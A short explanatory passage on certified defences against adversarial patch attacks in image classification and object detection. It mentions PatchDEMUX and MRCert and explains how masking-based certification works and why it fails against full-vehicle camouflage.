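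*PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes certified defences as methods with a provable guarantee against any patch attack within stated limits. The guarantee is a lower bound on worst-case performance, so it also covers attacks within those limits that nobody has invented yet. Such defences exist for image classification and 2D object detection, and *PatchDEMUX* extends them to multi-label classification, where one image can have several labels. More recent work includes *MRCert* (2026).

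The limits usually include the size of the patch. One common method covers different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one version hides the patch completely, and then checks whether the results agree. This can work for a sticker on the back of a van, but not for a car wrapped entirely in camouflage, because covering the pattern would also cover the car.
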